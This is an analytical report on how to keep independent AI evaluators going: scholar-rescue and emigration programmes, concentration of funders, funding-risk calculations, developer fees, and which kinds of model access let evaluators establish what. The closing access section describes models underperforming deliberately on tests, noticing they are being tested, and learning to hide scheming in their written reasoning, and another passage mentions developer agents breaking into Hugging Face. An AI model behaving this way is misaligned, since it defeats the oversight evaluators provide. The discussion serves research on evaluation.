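The study of emigration supports building contacts abroad for AI evaluators before a crisis. The ties that helped in the 1930s were to colleagues who had already left, so the closest equivalent would be to help two or three people from an organisation settle abroad early. They could then vouch for the others. This may matter more for evaluators than for most scientists, because evaluators do some of their best work under confidentiality agreements and can't show it to a new employer.

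The first people to leave would probably influence where the rest went. If they joined a developer, they might draw their former colleagues after them, and outside evaluation would lose them all. A rescue fund should therefore look for a first host with room for more people. It should also pay for regular joint work with evaluators abroad, since the value of a professional tie seems to fall quickly once people stop working together.

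The case for keeping a team together depends on what the team does. Waldinger's results suggest that senior researchers can manage without their department colleagues but not without their co-authors. Evaluators who build and run the same tests work together as co-authors do, so separating them would probably hurt their work. Junior evaluators have the most to lose, as the mathematics students did, and a fund that rescued only well-known people would leave junior evaluators with no one to learn from.

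Evaluators also need current knowledge. Anyone with an internet connection can read published AI papers, so a researcher abroad is unlikely to wait 500 days for one. Losing the unpublished information that developers share under access agreements would be more serious. A chemist in 1917 could read the late journal issues when they arrived, but an evaluator who loses access may never see a model's training records. Even if access is restored after 500 days, the developer may already have released the model and replaced it.

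The comparison with bombing applies least well to AI safety research. A university with enough money could rebuild a bombed laboratory, but an evaluator can't buy a developer's permission to test an unreleased model. Evaluators who move abroad still know how to design a test and interpret the result, and they can teach others, much as the émigré chemists drew Americans into their fields. But a fund guided by the comparison might pay for salaries and leave equipment until later, which would suit a mathematician with a good library better than an evaluator who needs access to models.

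## What today's academic freedom programmes achieve

Successors to two of the 1930s rescue committees still place threatened scholars. Cara, in London, is the British council renamed. The Institute of International Education (IIE), whose head ran the Emergency Committee in New York, now runs the IIE Scholar Rescue Fund. France and Germany added national programmes in the 2010s. Since 2025, European governments and universities have spent much larger sums on attracting researchers from the United States, few of whom are in physical danger.

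### Grants for scholars in danger

The Scholar Rescue Fund pays $30,000 for a year at a host institution anywhere in the world, and most scholars can apply for a second and final year, according to IIE's *For Scholars*. The host usually adds salary or other support, as the New University in Exile Consortium's *IIE Scholar Rescue Fund Fellowships for Threatened Scholars* explains. The fund accepts public intellectuals as well as professors and researchers but, according to VALIDATE Network's *IIE-SRF Fellowship*, prefers those with a doctorate and substantial experience at a university or similar institution.

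IIE's *Now In Its 24th Year, Scholar Rescue Fund Surpasses 2,000th Fellowship* (2026) reports that the fund has awarded 2,003 fellowships. This total includes renewals, which made up six of the first 17 awards of 2026. IIE puts the number of people supported at more than 1,000, or at least 42 a year. Demand is much higher. Sudan alone accounted for more than a third of applications in the latest cycle, after war damaged or destroyed over 100 of its higher education institutions. The fund has supported 46 Sudanese scholars to date.

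France's PAUSE programme, which began in 2017, supports artists and threatened researchers. Researchers of any discipline and nationality can apply, according to Université Paris Nanterre's *PAUSE programme*. PAUSE pays up to 60% of the cost and the host pays the rest, according to the political scientist Pascale Laborier in CNRS Le Journal's *« Les trajectoires des scientifiques en exil sont trop souvent mal connues »*. In its first eight years, the programme helped nearly 700 researchers and artists at more than 140 institutions, according to Inspireurope+'s *Stakeholder Forum 2025* (2025).

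Germany's Philipp Schwartz Initiative is named after the pathologist who negotiated the thirty posts in Istanbul. The Humboldt Foundation runs it, pays for a full fellowship of up to 24 months and gives the host a lump sum towards its support for threatened researchers. A German institution has to nominate the scholars, who must be non-EU nationals in considerable and acute danger, according to TU Dortmund's *Call*. Ukrainet (2026) reported that the latest round offers up to 35 fellowships.

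Scholars at Risk and Cara help match scholars with hosts and check the threats against them, and Scholars at Risk also campaigns for academics under attack. A German university that nominates a scholar to the Humboldt Foundation can use either organisation's assessment as proof that the scholar is in danger, so the foundation doesn't have to investigate every threat itself. A fund for AI evaluators could also use outside assessors, but it would need different ones, because neither organisation specialises in judging whether a developer closed an account in retaliation.

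### Where the fellows go afterwards

These programmes often publish how many people they have helped, but they publish little about what those people did next. The consultancy Technopolis evaluated the German programme in 2019. It surveyed project leaders, mentors and fellows from the first four selection rounds, which ran from May 2016 to August 2018, and conducted interviews. According to the Humboldt Foundation's *Evaluation of the Philipp Schwartz Initiative*, Technopolis concluded that the programme had largely achieved its goals and the fellows had been able to resume their research.

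On later careers, the foundation's summary reports only that everyone involved was looking to the period after the fellowship. Technopolis could hardly have found out much more in 2019, when a fellow selected in August 2018 for 24 months would still have been on the grant. The evaluation is therefore good evidence that the fellowships got people back to work, but it came too early to show how many found lasting posts.

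Technopolis also found a fault in paying fellows by stipend. Most of their colleagues had employment contracts with the university, and many fellows felt this difference made it harder to fit in. It could matter more for an AI evaluator, because a developer that shares confidential material usually wants an organisation to take responsibility for the people who see it, and a university may be reluctant to do that for someone it doesn't employ.

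Laborier told the French magazine CNRS Le Journal that the paths of exiled scientists are too often poorly known. Economists have traced almost all of the Jewish academics dismissed in the 1930s. Today's fellows should be easier to follow, since most have email addresses and publication records online.

If selection committees keep their rankings, a researcher could compare the careers of people who narrowly won a fellowship and people who narrowly missed one, five years after the decision. The two groups should be similar in quality, so a difference would probably be due to the grant. Each round is small, so the study would have to combine many rounds.

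### Offers to researchers in the United States

Aix-Marseille University launched Safe Place for Science in 2025 for researchers at American institutions who could no longer work freely. In *First international researchers hosted at Aix-Marseille University* (French Ministry of Higher Education, Research and Space, 2026), the university's president, Éric Berton, says it received 600 applications and took in 31 researchers, about 5%. The university paid for 20 of them, and the state paid for the other 11 through its Choose France for Science programme.

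Courthouse News' *American scientists turn to French university amid Trump research crackdown* (2025) gave the university's budget as $16.3 million, or about €15 million at the exchange rate of early spring 2025. Divided among 20 people over three years, that is €250,000 per person per year. This is roughly nine times an IIE grant, but IIE's hosts usually add their own money, and the French sum presumably covers research costs as well as salaries.

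Marseille's acceptance rate is close to the Emergency Committee's 5.6%, but the two figures measure different things. The committee's rate covers twelve years of appeals from people whom the Nazis had driven out or were threatening. Some of those it turned away had nowhere else to go, and in 1940 a rejection could lead to a scholar's death. Marseille's rate covers one university's intake, and many of its applicants still had jobs or could apply to other countries, so for most of them a rejection was only a disappointment. The university could pay for only 20 of the 31 itself, or 3.3% of the applications.

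Choose France for Science has a budget of €100 million to recruit researchers working abroad, according to the ministry's *The Choose France for Science initiative* (2026). The state pays up to half the cost of each project, to a maximum of €2.5 million, for two or three years. The host, local authorities or private donors pay the rest, and recipients promise to apply for a competitive European or international grant at the end. By January 19, 2026, the jury had chosen 46 people, 41 of them from American institutions, according to the ministry's *Profile of the first 46 recipients* (2026). The 46 successful applications were 39% of the 119 submitted, but about 2% of the more than 2,000 started on the website.

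The European Union launched Choose Europe for Science in May 2025 with €500 million. On December 3, 2026, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen added €700 million for the European Research Council, bringing the total to €1.85 billion, according to InfoEUROPA's *La financiación de «Choose Europe for Science» asciende a 1.850 millones* (2026). Much of this money funds the EU's ordinary competitive grants, which European researchers can also win. The Brussels Times reported in *EU triples research funding to €1.85b as global scientists flock to EU* (2026) that member states run more than 110 related schemes. About 30 of these have selected over 1,500 researchers, including 340 through schemes that governments launched or strengthened in 2025 to attract foreign talent.

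That number is small compared with how many researchers are considering leaving. *The U.S. is losing its scientists. These countries are cashing in* (Scoles, 2026) reports that in a *Nature* poll in March 2025, 803 of the 1,030 postdocs and doctoral students who replied were considering a move abroad. People who want to leave are more likely to answer such a poll, and many who consider moving never do. Nobody can count the departures nationally, according to *‘I don’t think here is our home anymore’* (2026), an Associated Press story in Fortune, though university officials describe losing one or two top faculty each. A White House spokesperson replied that the president was ending waste and funding "real science".

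### Short contracts

A three-year contract is a poor exchange for a permanent job. One American scientist visiting Marseille told Courthouse News that she would need an offer of 10 or 20 years, and that most such offers were coming from China. Most of the recruits are professors aged about 50, according to Berton, so their contracts will end long before they retire. He said "we will see" how to sustain the posts once the contracts end.

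Funding people for longer means funding fewer of them. At €250,000 per person a year, €15 million supports 20 people for three years or six people for ten. A university that chose six would turn away 14 more applicants and rely heavily on having chosen well. Choose France lets a host offer a permanent position from the start, but France fills most permanent research posts through national competitions. Laborier and Wauquier argue in *Les libertés académiques une affaire d'État* that this system protects those who get in but responds slowly to emergencies.

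Three years would suit an evaluator better than it suits a professor, because a team could test several generations of models in that time. The grant application at the end is the weak point, because a jury of academics would probably judge it by publications, and some of an evaluator's best work may be confidential.

### Slow entry

Delay has been deadly for some scholars. In October 2025, 25 artists and scientists selected by PAUSE were still stuck in Gaza with their families, although jobs and housing were waiting for them in France, according to PAUSE's *Comment aider les scientifiques et les artistes à poursuivre leurs travaux* (2025). Another person it had selected, the architect Ahmed Shamia, had died that May after an Israeli bombardment. PAUSE asked the French state to restart evacuations, which grants could not pay for. The Rockefeller Foundation had the same problem with its emergency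 grants in 1940.

Placing people closer to home can avoid some of these barriers. Last year, 30% of IIE's fellows took posts in their home regions, as a Sudanese horticulturist did in South Africa. Scoles reports that Europe has sped up visa and residence procedures for researchers coming from the United States.

Visas account for only part of the wait. Kartik Sheth, NASA's deputy chief scientist, learned on March 10, 2025 that the agency was abolishing his department. Almost a year later, the French ministry's *Kartik Sheth, from NASA to Marseille* (2026) still described his move in the future tense. In Germany, the 2026 deadlines were February 13 and August 21. Fellowships from the August round start in January 2027 at the earliest, so a scholar who needed help on February 14 would have had to wait more than ten months.

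### Competition with local researchers

Choose France doesn't follow Rutherford's rule of leaving local universities' money alone, because the host or its partners must pay at least half of each project's cost. Some of their contribution might otherwise have paid for local posts, so a European scientist on a fixed-term contract might reasonably ask why a university that couldn't keep her has found €750,000 for an American professor.

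Berton answers that a professor brings "an entire ecosystem" of postdocs and doctoral students. Sheth, for example, plans to build a team in Marseille, which would benefit local people if he hires them. The EU's latest increase also includes extra grants for early-career researchers, which Europeans can win too.

The application figures suggest that the extra competition comes from researchers already in Europe as well as from those outside. Applications for the EU's main postdoctoral fellowships doubled in two years to 21,627, according to The Brussels Times. Those from outside the European research system rose by 149% and now make up more than 40% of the total. That implies an increase from about 3,500 to 8,700, which is roughly half of the additional applications. For the European Research Council's grants to young scientists, applications from outside rose by 41.5% while the total rose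 by 60%. If both figures cover the same period, the share of applications from outside fell.

AI evaluators would probably cost more than most academics, and a university department that resented them for it, even unfairly, might be slow to defend them when a developer complained.

### Recruitment presented as rescue

Semafor's *EU looks to poach US scientists amid research funding cuts* (2026) uses the blunter word "poach" rather than "asylum", and the selection rules partly justify it. Choose France is aimed at "top-level researchers", and eight of its first 33 recipients were French citizens, according to the ministry's *Profil des 33 premiers lauréats* (2025). A programme meant to help the people most at risk would probably have chosen more junior researchers, since Scoles reports that the American cuts affect them most.

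But many recipients did have something to escape from. Sheth lost his job overnight. Eight of the 46 came from Columbia University, which had lost hundreds of millions of dollars in government funding. Christine Stawitz told the Associated Press that she left the US ocean and atmosphere agency for a British university after a request to remove references to climate change and diversity from websites. A government can recruit such people for its own benefit and still help them greatly, as Turkey did in 1933. Publicity about star professors does harm when it makes the public think that the scholars in real danger have already been helped. For the cost of one year of a Marseille post, IIE could give about nine threatened scholars a year's grant.

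Agence Europe's *‘Choose Europe for Science’ initiative* (2026) reported that in April 2026 the European Commission chose the first 16 projects of a Choose Europe pilot to attract and keep researchers in fields including AI. A government that recruits researchers because it wants a stronger AI industry may prefer people who build models to people who criticise them. It may also welcome an evaluator who tests American models, then become less friendly when that person tests a local company's. An evaluator should ask for a written promise of freedom to publish before moving, while the host is still keen to recruit them.

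Publicity creates another risk. At the university's welcome event in June 2025, Berton named Trump as the reason for the programme, with five of the American scientists standing beside him. Others had asked reporters not to name them because they feared for their work in the United States or their safety at the border. Like the British council in 1933, a host for AI evaluators would have practical reasons to be discreet. Its guests would need access to models from American companies, some of which also want government contracts.

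### Whether an AI evaluator would qualify

An American evaluator who lost a grant would almost certainly fail the German test of acute personal danger, and would have a weak case for PAUSE or the Scholar Rescue Fund. A foreign evaluator in the United States who lost their visa and faced prison at home for past criticism of the government could meet the German test, which is based on the threat in the person's country of origin. They would still need to find a German institution willing to nominate them.

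Choose France is a better fit. Digital technology and AI is one of its seven priority areas, and it accepts people who can't continue a scientific career where they live, according to the ministry's *The Choose France for Science programme* (2026). It also takes experienced researchers who aren't under threat. But its candidate categories are academic, from postdocs to established researchers, and a French institution has to offer the project. A computer scientist with many papers would have a good chance, but an engineer who left university after a first degree and now builds excellent tests at a non-profit would have much less to show the jury.

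All of these programmes select individuals, but much AI evaluation is done by teams. The fictional twelve-person evaluator would need more than a third of the places in a German round that covers every discipline. If all twelve staff won Scholar Rescue Fund grants, they would receive a total of $360,000 for the year, compared with the $3 million their organisation used to spend. Host contributions would help, but few universities could make up the difference, let alone supply the compute.

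A Choose France project could achieve more. With the maximum state funding and an equal sum from other sources, it would have €5 million, or about €1.7 million a year for three years. That is more than half of the fictional evaluator's old budget, and one senior researcher could use it to hire former colleagues and pay for computing time. The researcher would still have to renegotiate access to unreleased models.

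None of the recipients described here works on AI safety. The French ministry groups digital technology and AI under one heading in its results, so its figures can't show whether any of the other recipients do. The first evaluator to apply may therefore have to explain to a jury of academics what an evaluator does. A donor could make that application much easier by promising in advance to cover a French host's half of the money. If the jury approved the application, the state could match the gift euro for euro, up to €2.5 million.

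## What the accounts of funders and evaluators show about diversification

An evaluator that wants several funders has only a few large ones to approach. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) covers thirteen funders of AI safety work, including Manifund itself, a grant platform. Its funding estimates for 2026 total about $1.85 billion. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, accounts for about $1 billion, or 54%. That is well above Rockefeller's share of the money for rescuing academics in the early 1930s, which was a third.

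| Funder | Expected giving in 2026 | Main source of the money | Takes general applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $1 billion | Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna | No |
| OpenAI Foundation | $250 million | A large stake in OpenAI | No |
| Longview Philanthropy | $200 million | Major donors it advises | No |
| Astralis Foundation | $100 million | More than a dozen donors in several countries | No |
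| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | $64 million | Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, and Moskovitz | Yes |
| Lightcone Commons | $45 million | Tallinn, Moskovitz and others | Yes |
| Seven others | $193 million | Various | Four of the seven |

These figures are rough and count some money twice, for example when Coefficient Giving funds an organisation that then makes its own grants. The OpenAI Foundation had not published a list of its AI safety grants by November 1. Without the foundation's $250 million, Coefficient Giving's share would be 62%.

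Companies and governments give much less to outside researchers. The developers' joint AI Safety Fund began in 2023 with a little over $10 million and now seems to be winding down. By contrast, *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to AI safety and security in August. That is about four times the British AI safety institute's annual budget and slightly more than Coefficient Giving committed in all of 2025.

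Concentration has still fallen, because other funders are growing too. In 2025 Coefficient Giving supplied $409 million of the $566 million on Manifund's list, or 72%. A standard way to measure concentration is to square each funder's share, add the squares, and divide one by the total. Four equal funders give 4 × (1/4)² = 1/4, so the result is four. The result is 1.8 for the 2025 list and 3.0 for the 2026 list, so today's thirteen funders are about as diverse as three equal ones.

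An evaluator that has just lost a grant has fewer options than this suggests. The six funders that take general applications expect to give about $142 million, 8% of the total, and three-quarters of that goes through SFF and Lightcone Commons. Moskovitz, who also funds Coefficient Giving, supplied $29 million of the $63 million in SFF's main 2026 round. An evaluator that lost its Coefficient Giving grant could apply to both SFF and Lightcone Commons and still be asking Moskovitz for money.

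Some evaluators depend on one funder far more than the field as a whole does. Epoch AI lists about $50.1 million in donations since 2022, of which $47.8 million (96%) came from Coefficient Giving. METR's list of more than a dozen supporters includes grants that SFF recommended but does not include Coefficient Giving. The list gives no amounts, so one supporter could still provide most of METR's funding.

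### Money from AI shares

The next large source of money will probably be people who own shares in AI developers. Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, and *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) puts the value of that pledge at $112 billion at the IPO price. Many employees also plan to give, but most of them cannot sell or donate the bulk of their shares until spring.

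Nobody can yet budget on the money Anthropic's founders have pledged. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, reported that the company's own filing describes the pledge as voluntary and revocable. Her valuation used the last private share price, from less than a month before the listing. The pledge gained about 40% on paper within weeks, and a fall in the share price could erase that gain as quickly.

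Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects to advise some of the new donors. He said in an interview (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*) that AI fortunes could add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, and denied that his organisation was the "Anthropic Foundation". TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* draws on the same interview to warn that if the money for checking AI companies comes from their shares, a crash would cut it just as the case for checking them grew stronger.

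TNW's argument applies to future funding, since most of what Coefficient Giving has spent came from an older Facebook fortune. It also depends on why the shares fall. Evaluators would have less to test if the cause were stalled AI progress, but more work and less income if it were a disaster caused by a model. Epoch AI invests part of its funds in AI and chip companies, within a wider portfolio, because the gains would come when its work matters most. This protects it if AI booms, but in a crash its savings and its donors' wealth could shrink together.

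Some organisations have tried to limit their financial ties to AI companies. Manifund reports that Coefficient Giving and the Moskovitz foundation now give their stakes in AI companies to a malaria charity by default. This partly answers Bak-Coleman's complaint about donors who invest in AI, although it does not cover a donor's private holdings. METR's rule against gifts from AI developers' employees was once looser. Elizabeth Barnes wrote that METR would consider such gifts if the donors were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. The stricter rule makes METR more credible but cuts it off from much of the new money.

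### A funder that collapsed and a group that ran out of donors

The FTX Future Fund, the grant-making arm of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency business, opened in February 2022. Its team resigned on November 10, a day before FTX filed for bankruptcy, and warned in a letter quoted by Fortune (2022) that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its committed grants. The American Bankruptcy Institute (ABI, 2023) reported that some university researchers never received promised money, while others tried to repay their grants before anyone could order them to. The newsletter article *Who Funds the Watchdogs* puts the loss to AI safety at roughly $32 million a year.

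Money that grantees had already received was at risk too. To repay FTX's creditors, the people running its bankruptcy asked charities to return donations, and recovered about $70 million from more than 50 of them without going to court. The charity Effective Ventures settled for $26.8 million, according to Robinson's *EV updates*. According to a report on Longterm Wiki, FTX also sought $4.9 million from the Center for Applied Rationality and Lightcone. By early 2023 Lightcone had spent its money, much of it on renovating a property, and had nothing left to return. The deadline for new claims passed in November 2024.

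A donor's collapse can cost an evaluator part of its reserve as well as its future income. If an evaluator has $1 million in the bank and received $400,000 from a donor who turns out to be a fraud, it may be unwise to spend more than $600,000 until any claims to recover the donation are settled or the deadline for filing them passes.

The Center for AI Policy closed in 2025 without any such collapse. It lobbied the US Congress for strong AI safety laws and held more than 400 meetings with congressional staff in two years, but it could not raise enough money to continue. It failed partly because it hired too quickly and put some people in the wrong jobs. Donors were also selective about funding lobbying, partly because they feared it would make AI safety a partisan issue, and many American foundations cannot give to the type of legal entity that lobbying groups use.

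Donors who read the same evidence and share the same worries may all stop funding a group in the same year, even without coordinating. Evaluators are safer than lobbyists because more donors like to fund research. But evaluators could also lose their donors all at once if, for example, the Foundation for Freedom Online persuaded donors that testing AI models had become partisan.

A funder may also object to something a grantee says in public. On October 3, 2026, three days after announcing its main round, SFF withdrew a recommended grant because of the researcher's public statements, which it called contrary to its values. It had already paid him an earlier grant.

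### Redwood Research's missing revenue

*Who Funds the Watchdogs* uses Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI models, as its main example of fragile funding. It reports that Redwood's revenue fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024. The tax filings in ProPublica's *Redwood Research Group Inc* confirm both numbers but also show how much Redwood spent and had left.

| Year | Revenue | Expenses | Net assets at year end |
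|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $13.9 million | $2.3 million | $11.6 million |
| 2022 | $12.0 million | $12.8 million | $10.9 million |
| 2023 | $10.0 million | $12.6 million | $8.3 million |
| 2024 | $0.02 million | $2.9 million | $6.5 million |

Accounting rules can make such a fall look worse than it is. An American charity generally records a firm promise of money as revenue in the year the donor makes it, even if the grant is meant to last longer. In August 2022, for example, Open Philanthropy granted Redwood $10.7 million over 18 months. Spread evenly from that month, the grant would provide $3.0 million in 2022, $7.1 million in 2023 and $0.6 million in 2024. If Redwood recorded it all at once, as seems likely from its large 2022 revenue, the accounts would show $10.7 million from the grant in 2022 and nothing from it afterwards. A reader who looked only at revenue would think the donor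 had stopped funding Redwood, although the grant was still paying for most of its work in 2023.

Redwood did shrink, so accounting does not explain everything. Its expenses fell by 77% in 2024 and its salaries fell from $3.3 million to $0.7 million, after several technical staff had left during 2023. Part of the drop may have come from moving the costs of Constellation, a shared research centre, out of Redwood's accounts. Redwood had employed a head of operations for the centre in 2022.

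Even so, Redwood was not in a financial emergency in 2024. Over the four years it took in $36.0 million and spent $30.6 million, and its remaining assets would have lasted another 27 months at its 2024 rate of spending. Several years of revenue, together with the number of months net assets would cover, therefore give a better picture of an evaluator's finances than a single year's revenue.

The filings support the article's complaint about concentrated funding better than its account of a collapse. Open Philanthropy announced $9.4 million for Redwood in 2021 and $5.3 million in 2023. Together with the August 2022 grant, these total $25.4 million, equal to 72% of the contributions Redwood recorded in those three years. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, sat on Redwood's board until November 2023. According to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, he joined Anthropic in 2025 and is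 married to its president, Daniela Amodei. The article found no evidence that his job there had influenced Coefficient Giving's grants.

Redwood has since grown quickly. Coefficient Giving gave it $36.6 million in November 2025, and Coefficient Giving's staff recently recommended giving it more than $70 million over the next two years. When OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, Redwood's chief scientist and two METR researchers spent six days at OpenAI investigating. Berger told Smith that organisations like Redwood would not exist without philanthropy, which is probably true. A single large donor can also act quickly. Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for a new mathematics institute 12 days after the first conversation.

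But this kind of growth makes a grantee's funding harder for anyone else to replace. Redwood's new support is about $35 million a year, twelve times what it spent in 2024. Replacing it would take more than half of SFF's main 2026 round, which 114 organisations share.

### Four funders instead of one

If each funder has a 10% chance of leaving in any year, an evaluator with one funder has a 10% chance of losing all its income. If it has four such funders, who each give a quarter of its income and decide independently, the chance that none leaves is 0.9⁴, or 65.6%. The chance that exactly one leaves is 4 × 0.1 × 0.9³, or 29.2%. That leaves a 5.2% chance of losing half the income or more. The chance that all four leave is 0.1⁴, or 0.01%.

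| Funders | Chance of losing half or more | Chance of losing everything |
|---|---|---|
| One | 10% | 10% |
| One giving 70% and three giving 10% each | 10% | 0.01% |
| Four equal and independent | 5.2% | 0.01% |
| Four equal, with a 2% chance of a common shock | 5.5% | 2.0% |
| Four equal, all dependent on one fortune | 10% | 10% |

The average loss is 10% of income in every row, so having four funders does not reduce it. Four funders also make some loss more likely, because at least one of them leaves in 34% of years. The benefit is that an evaluator can usually survive losing a quarter of its income.

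Small donors give little protection to an evaluator that still gets 70% of its money from one foundation, like the fictional evaluator with twelve staff. They make it very unlikely that the evaluator will lose all its funding, but the chance of losing more than half is still 10%.

In the fourth row, each funder's total risk is still 10%, but two percentage points of it are assumed to come from an event that removes all four, such as a stock market crash. The chance of losing half or more barely changes, but the chance of losing everything becomes 200 times higher. If the funders all draw on the same fortune, they leave together, and the chance of losing everything goes back up to 10%. The same happens if their fortunes are separate but they would all stop giving when one government threatened them.

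The 10% figure is an assumption, but funders do disappear. The Long-Term Future Fund gave $5 million to $6 million a year until 2024. It closed in August 2026, and a smaller fund replaced it. Manifund also reports that the Navigation Fund once announced $20 million a year for AI safety, which seems not to have materialised.

Funding diversity is hard to judge from a list of names, as the example of FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, shows. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names five principal supporters of its plan to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30: Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, SFF, the Georgetown University research centre CSET, and the developers' AI Safety Fund. FAR.AI argues that diverse funding will help it survive changes in what donors want. That is plausible, but the announcement does not give the amount from each funder. The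 concentration measure would be five if all five gave the same amount, but only 1.5 if one gave 80% and the others 5% each. The AI Safety Fund has also announced no new grants in 2026, and the five are less independent than they look because SFF now distributes some of Moskovitz's money.

### What the remedies cost

The fictional evaluator, with its $3 million budget and $1 million reserve, could protect its income in several ways, all of which cost something.

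| Remedy | Main cost | Helps most against | Can fail through |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reserve worth one year's spending | $2 million more that cannot pay for tests now | Any sudden loss of income | Claims for the return of old grants |
| An endowment | $75 million, if it spends 4% a year | Donors losing interest | A long fall in the markets |
| Three-year grants that end in different years | Donors lose the freedom to change their minds | Several grants ending together | A donor's bankruptcy |
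| A levy on developers, paid through a neutral body | A new law and an office to run it | Dependence on donors' goodwill | Repeal, or political control of the body |
| Small donors | Finding 30,000 people to give $100 a year each | One rich donor leaving | Damage to its reputation |
| Public money from several countries | Slow applications and national conditions | A crash in private fortunes | Several governments cutting budgets at once |

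A reserve lasts longer when the evaluator has several funders. If one of four equal funders left, the fictional evaluator would lose $62,500 a month, and its $1 million reserve would last 16 months. If all four left, the reserve would last four months. METR had enough money for about eight months of spending at the end of 2024, according to ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*. A growing organisation has to keep adding to its reserve, because doubling the budget halves how long the reserve lasts.

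An endowment takes far more money than annual grants to support the same budget. Coefficient Giving recently recommended $68 million for Epoch AI over three years, or nearly $23 million a year. As an endowment, the same money would provide only $2.7 million a year at a 4% withdrawal rate. Coefficient Giving thinks AI could transform the world within a few years and that grantees can use money better today than in two years. If that is right, an endowment would leave most of the money unspent when evaluators needed it most. If AI develops more slowly, evaluators who spent everything on rapid growth will have no savings when donors move on. A reserve that covers a year or two of spending is a reasonable compromise.

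Multi-year grants offer more protection when the donor pays early. Epoch AI's $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026 was almost exactly a third of the $68 million total, so the rest probably comes in yearly instalments. Instalments let a donor stop paying if the work goes badly, but also if the donor dislikes the results. A written agreement could allow the donor to stop only for misconduct or failure to do the work.

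Fast grants can fill only part of the gap. SFF has about 40 people who can approve grants between its main rounds, each with a budget of $400,000 to $500,000. One person's whole budget would fund the fictional evaluator for less than two months. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, decides on its Rapid Grants in five days on average, but the maximum grant of $20,000 would last the evaluator less than three days.

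Public money is the best protection against a fall in private donors' wealth, provided that it comes from more than one government. METR receives money from the UK's AI Security Institute and has a small contract with the European AI Office. But the conditions attached to public money often exclude specialist evaluators. AI Forge, an American programme for research on AI control and related problems, offers about $1.5 million for one year and takes applications only from US universities. An independent nonprofit would need a university partner, and a foreign nonprofit would probably have to find other funding.

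### Whether developer money always buys influence

Developers have plenty of money and benefit from credible testing, so they could pay for much of it. The objection is that they would also be buying influence. Even if a company doesn't ask for a favourable report, an evaluator that wants to be hired again knows the client would like one.

METR takes free model access but no fees from AI companies, and Barnes listed that access among METR's conflicting incentives. By contrast, Apollo Research generally charges a fair market price, according to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). It refuses payment that depends on the result, takes no separate grants or investments from the organisations it evaluates, and removes staff with a financial interest from the evaluation. Epoch AI also charges AI companies for some work, at or above industry consultants'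 prices, so that donors do not subsidise rich clients.

Charging a normal fee has advantages over accepting favours because other clients can pay the same fee, whereas only a developer can offer free use of its own model. But Apollo's rules cannot stop it from hoping for another contract.

The record of SaferAI, which grades developers' safety practices, suggests that financial ties do not always produce favorable ratings. According to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, its main funder is Tallinn, who led an early investment in Anthropic. SaferAI ranks Anthropic first, but it has cut the company's score from 2.2 to the equivalent of 1.7 out of 5. However, nobody knows what score an evaluator without that tie would have given.

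The best way to meet the objection is to have someone other than the developer decide who gets its money. OpenAI has given $7.5 million, about £5.6 million, to the Alignment Project, a fund of more than £27 million that the UK AI Security Institute created for research on making AI systems behave as intended. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says the grant does not influence how the fund chooses projects. Renaissance Philanthropy, a separate nonprofit, helps administer it. A researcher who publishes something OpenAI dislikes can therefore apply again without needing OpenAI's approval.

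This arrangement still depends on goodwill, because OpenAI supplied about a fifth of the fund and could decline to contribute next time. Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business also back the fund, so a downturn in the AI industry could reduce several contributions at once. The fund mostly pays for new research, which threatens a developer less than an inspection of its own models.

A compulsory levy would stop evaluators from depending on developers' goodwill. Suppose a law required large developers to pay 0.1% of their revenue into a fund, and a neutral body chose the evaluators. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue would pay $20 million a year, enough to fund six evaluators the size of the fictional one. If it disliked an evaluation, it could not pay less or hire a more lenient evaluator next time. It could still lobby to repeal the law or to put friendly people in charge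 of the body. The American testing centre lost two directors in one year, which shows how exposed such a body could be inside a government department. Fixed terms for its board and funding that does not need annual approval would help protect it.

Until such a levy exists, an evaluator that accepts fees can limit how much it depends on them. If the fictional evaluator took no more than a quarter of its income from any one developer, it could lose that client and use its reserve to stay at full size for 16 months. Its staff would then find it much easier to write a report that might lose them the contract.

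## Who controls access to models and the right to publish

An evaluator can cover a lost fee from its financial reserves, but it can't test an unreleased model unless the developer grants access. The developer can also use the access agreement to control what the evaluator tells the public.

### What each kind of access can show

| Access | What the evaluator gets | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
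|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The model's answers to chosen inputs | That the model can do something | Whether the tests missed other abilities |
| Model internals | The trained parameters, the model's internal activity, or permission to train it further | Whether further training brings out hidden abilities | How the model came to behave as it does |
| Training records | Copies of the model saved during training, and the tasks that trained it | When a behaviour appeared and what may have rewarded it | How the company uses the finished model |
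| Company records and staff | Incident reports, internal assessments, interviews | Whether safety claims match the company's own evidence | Whether the records are complete |
| Live internal systems | Permission to attack the company's safeguards | Whether the safeguards work today | Whether they will work on the next model |

Black-box tests are better at finding dangers than at ruling them out. A model that breaks into a computer during a test has shown that it can, but one that fails may have needed better instructions or may have underperformed deliberately.

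Even an evaluator with full access to a finished model can miss something that happened during training. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) cite a study of OpenAI's o3 model, whose written reasoning showed awareness of being tested 2% of the time early in one training run and more than 20% later on. They also warn that a model may scheme visibly halfway through training and then learn to make its written reasoning look innocent. In that case, an evaluator who saw only the released version would find nothing wrong.

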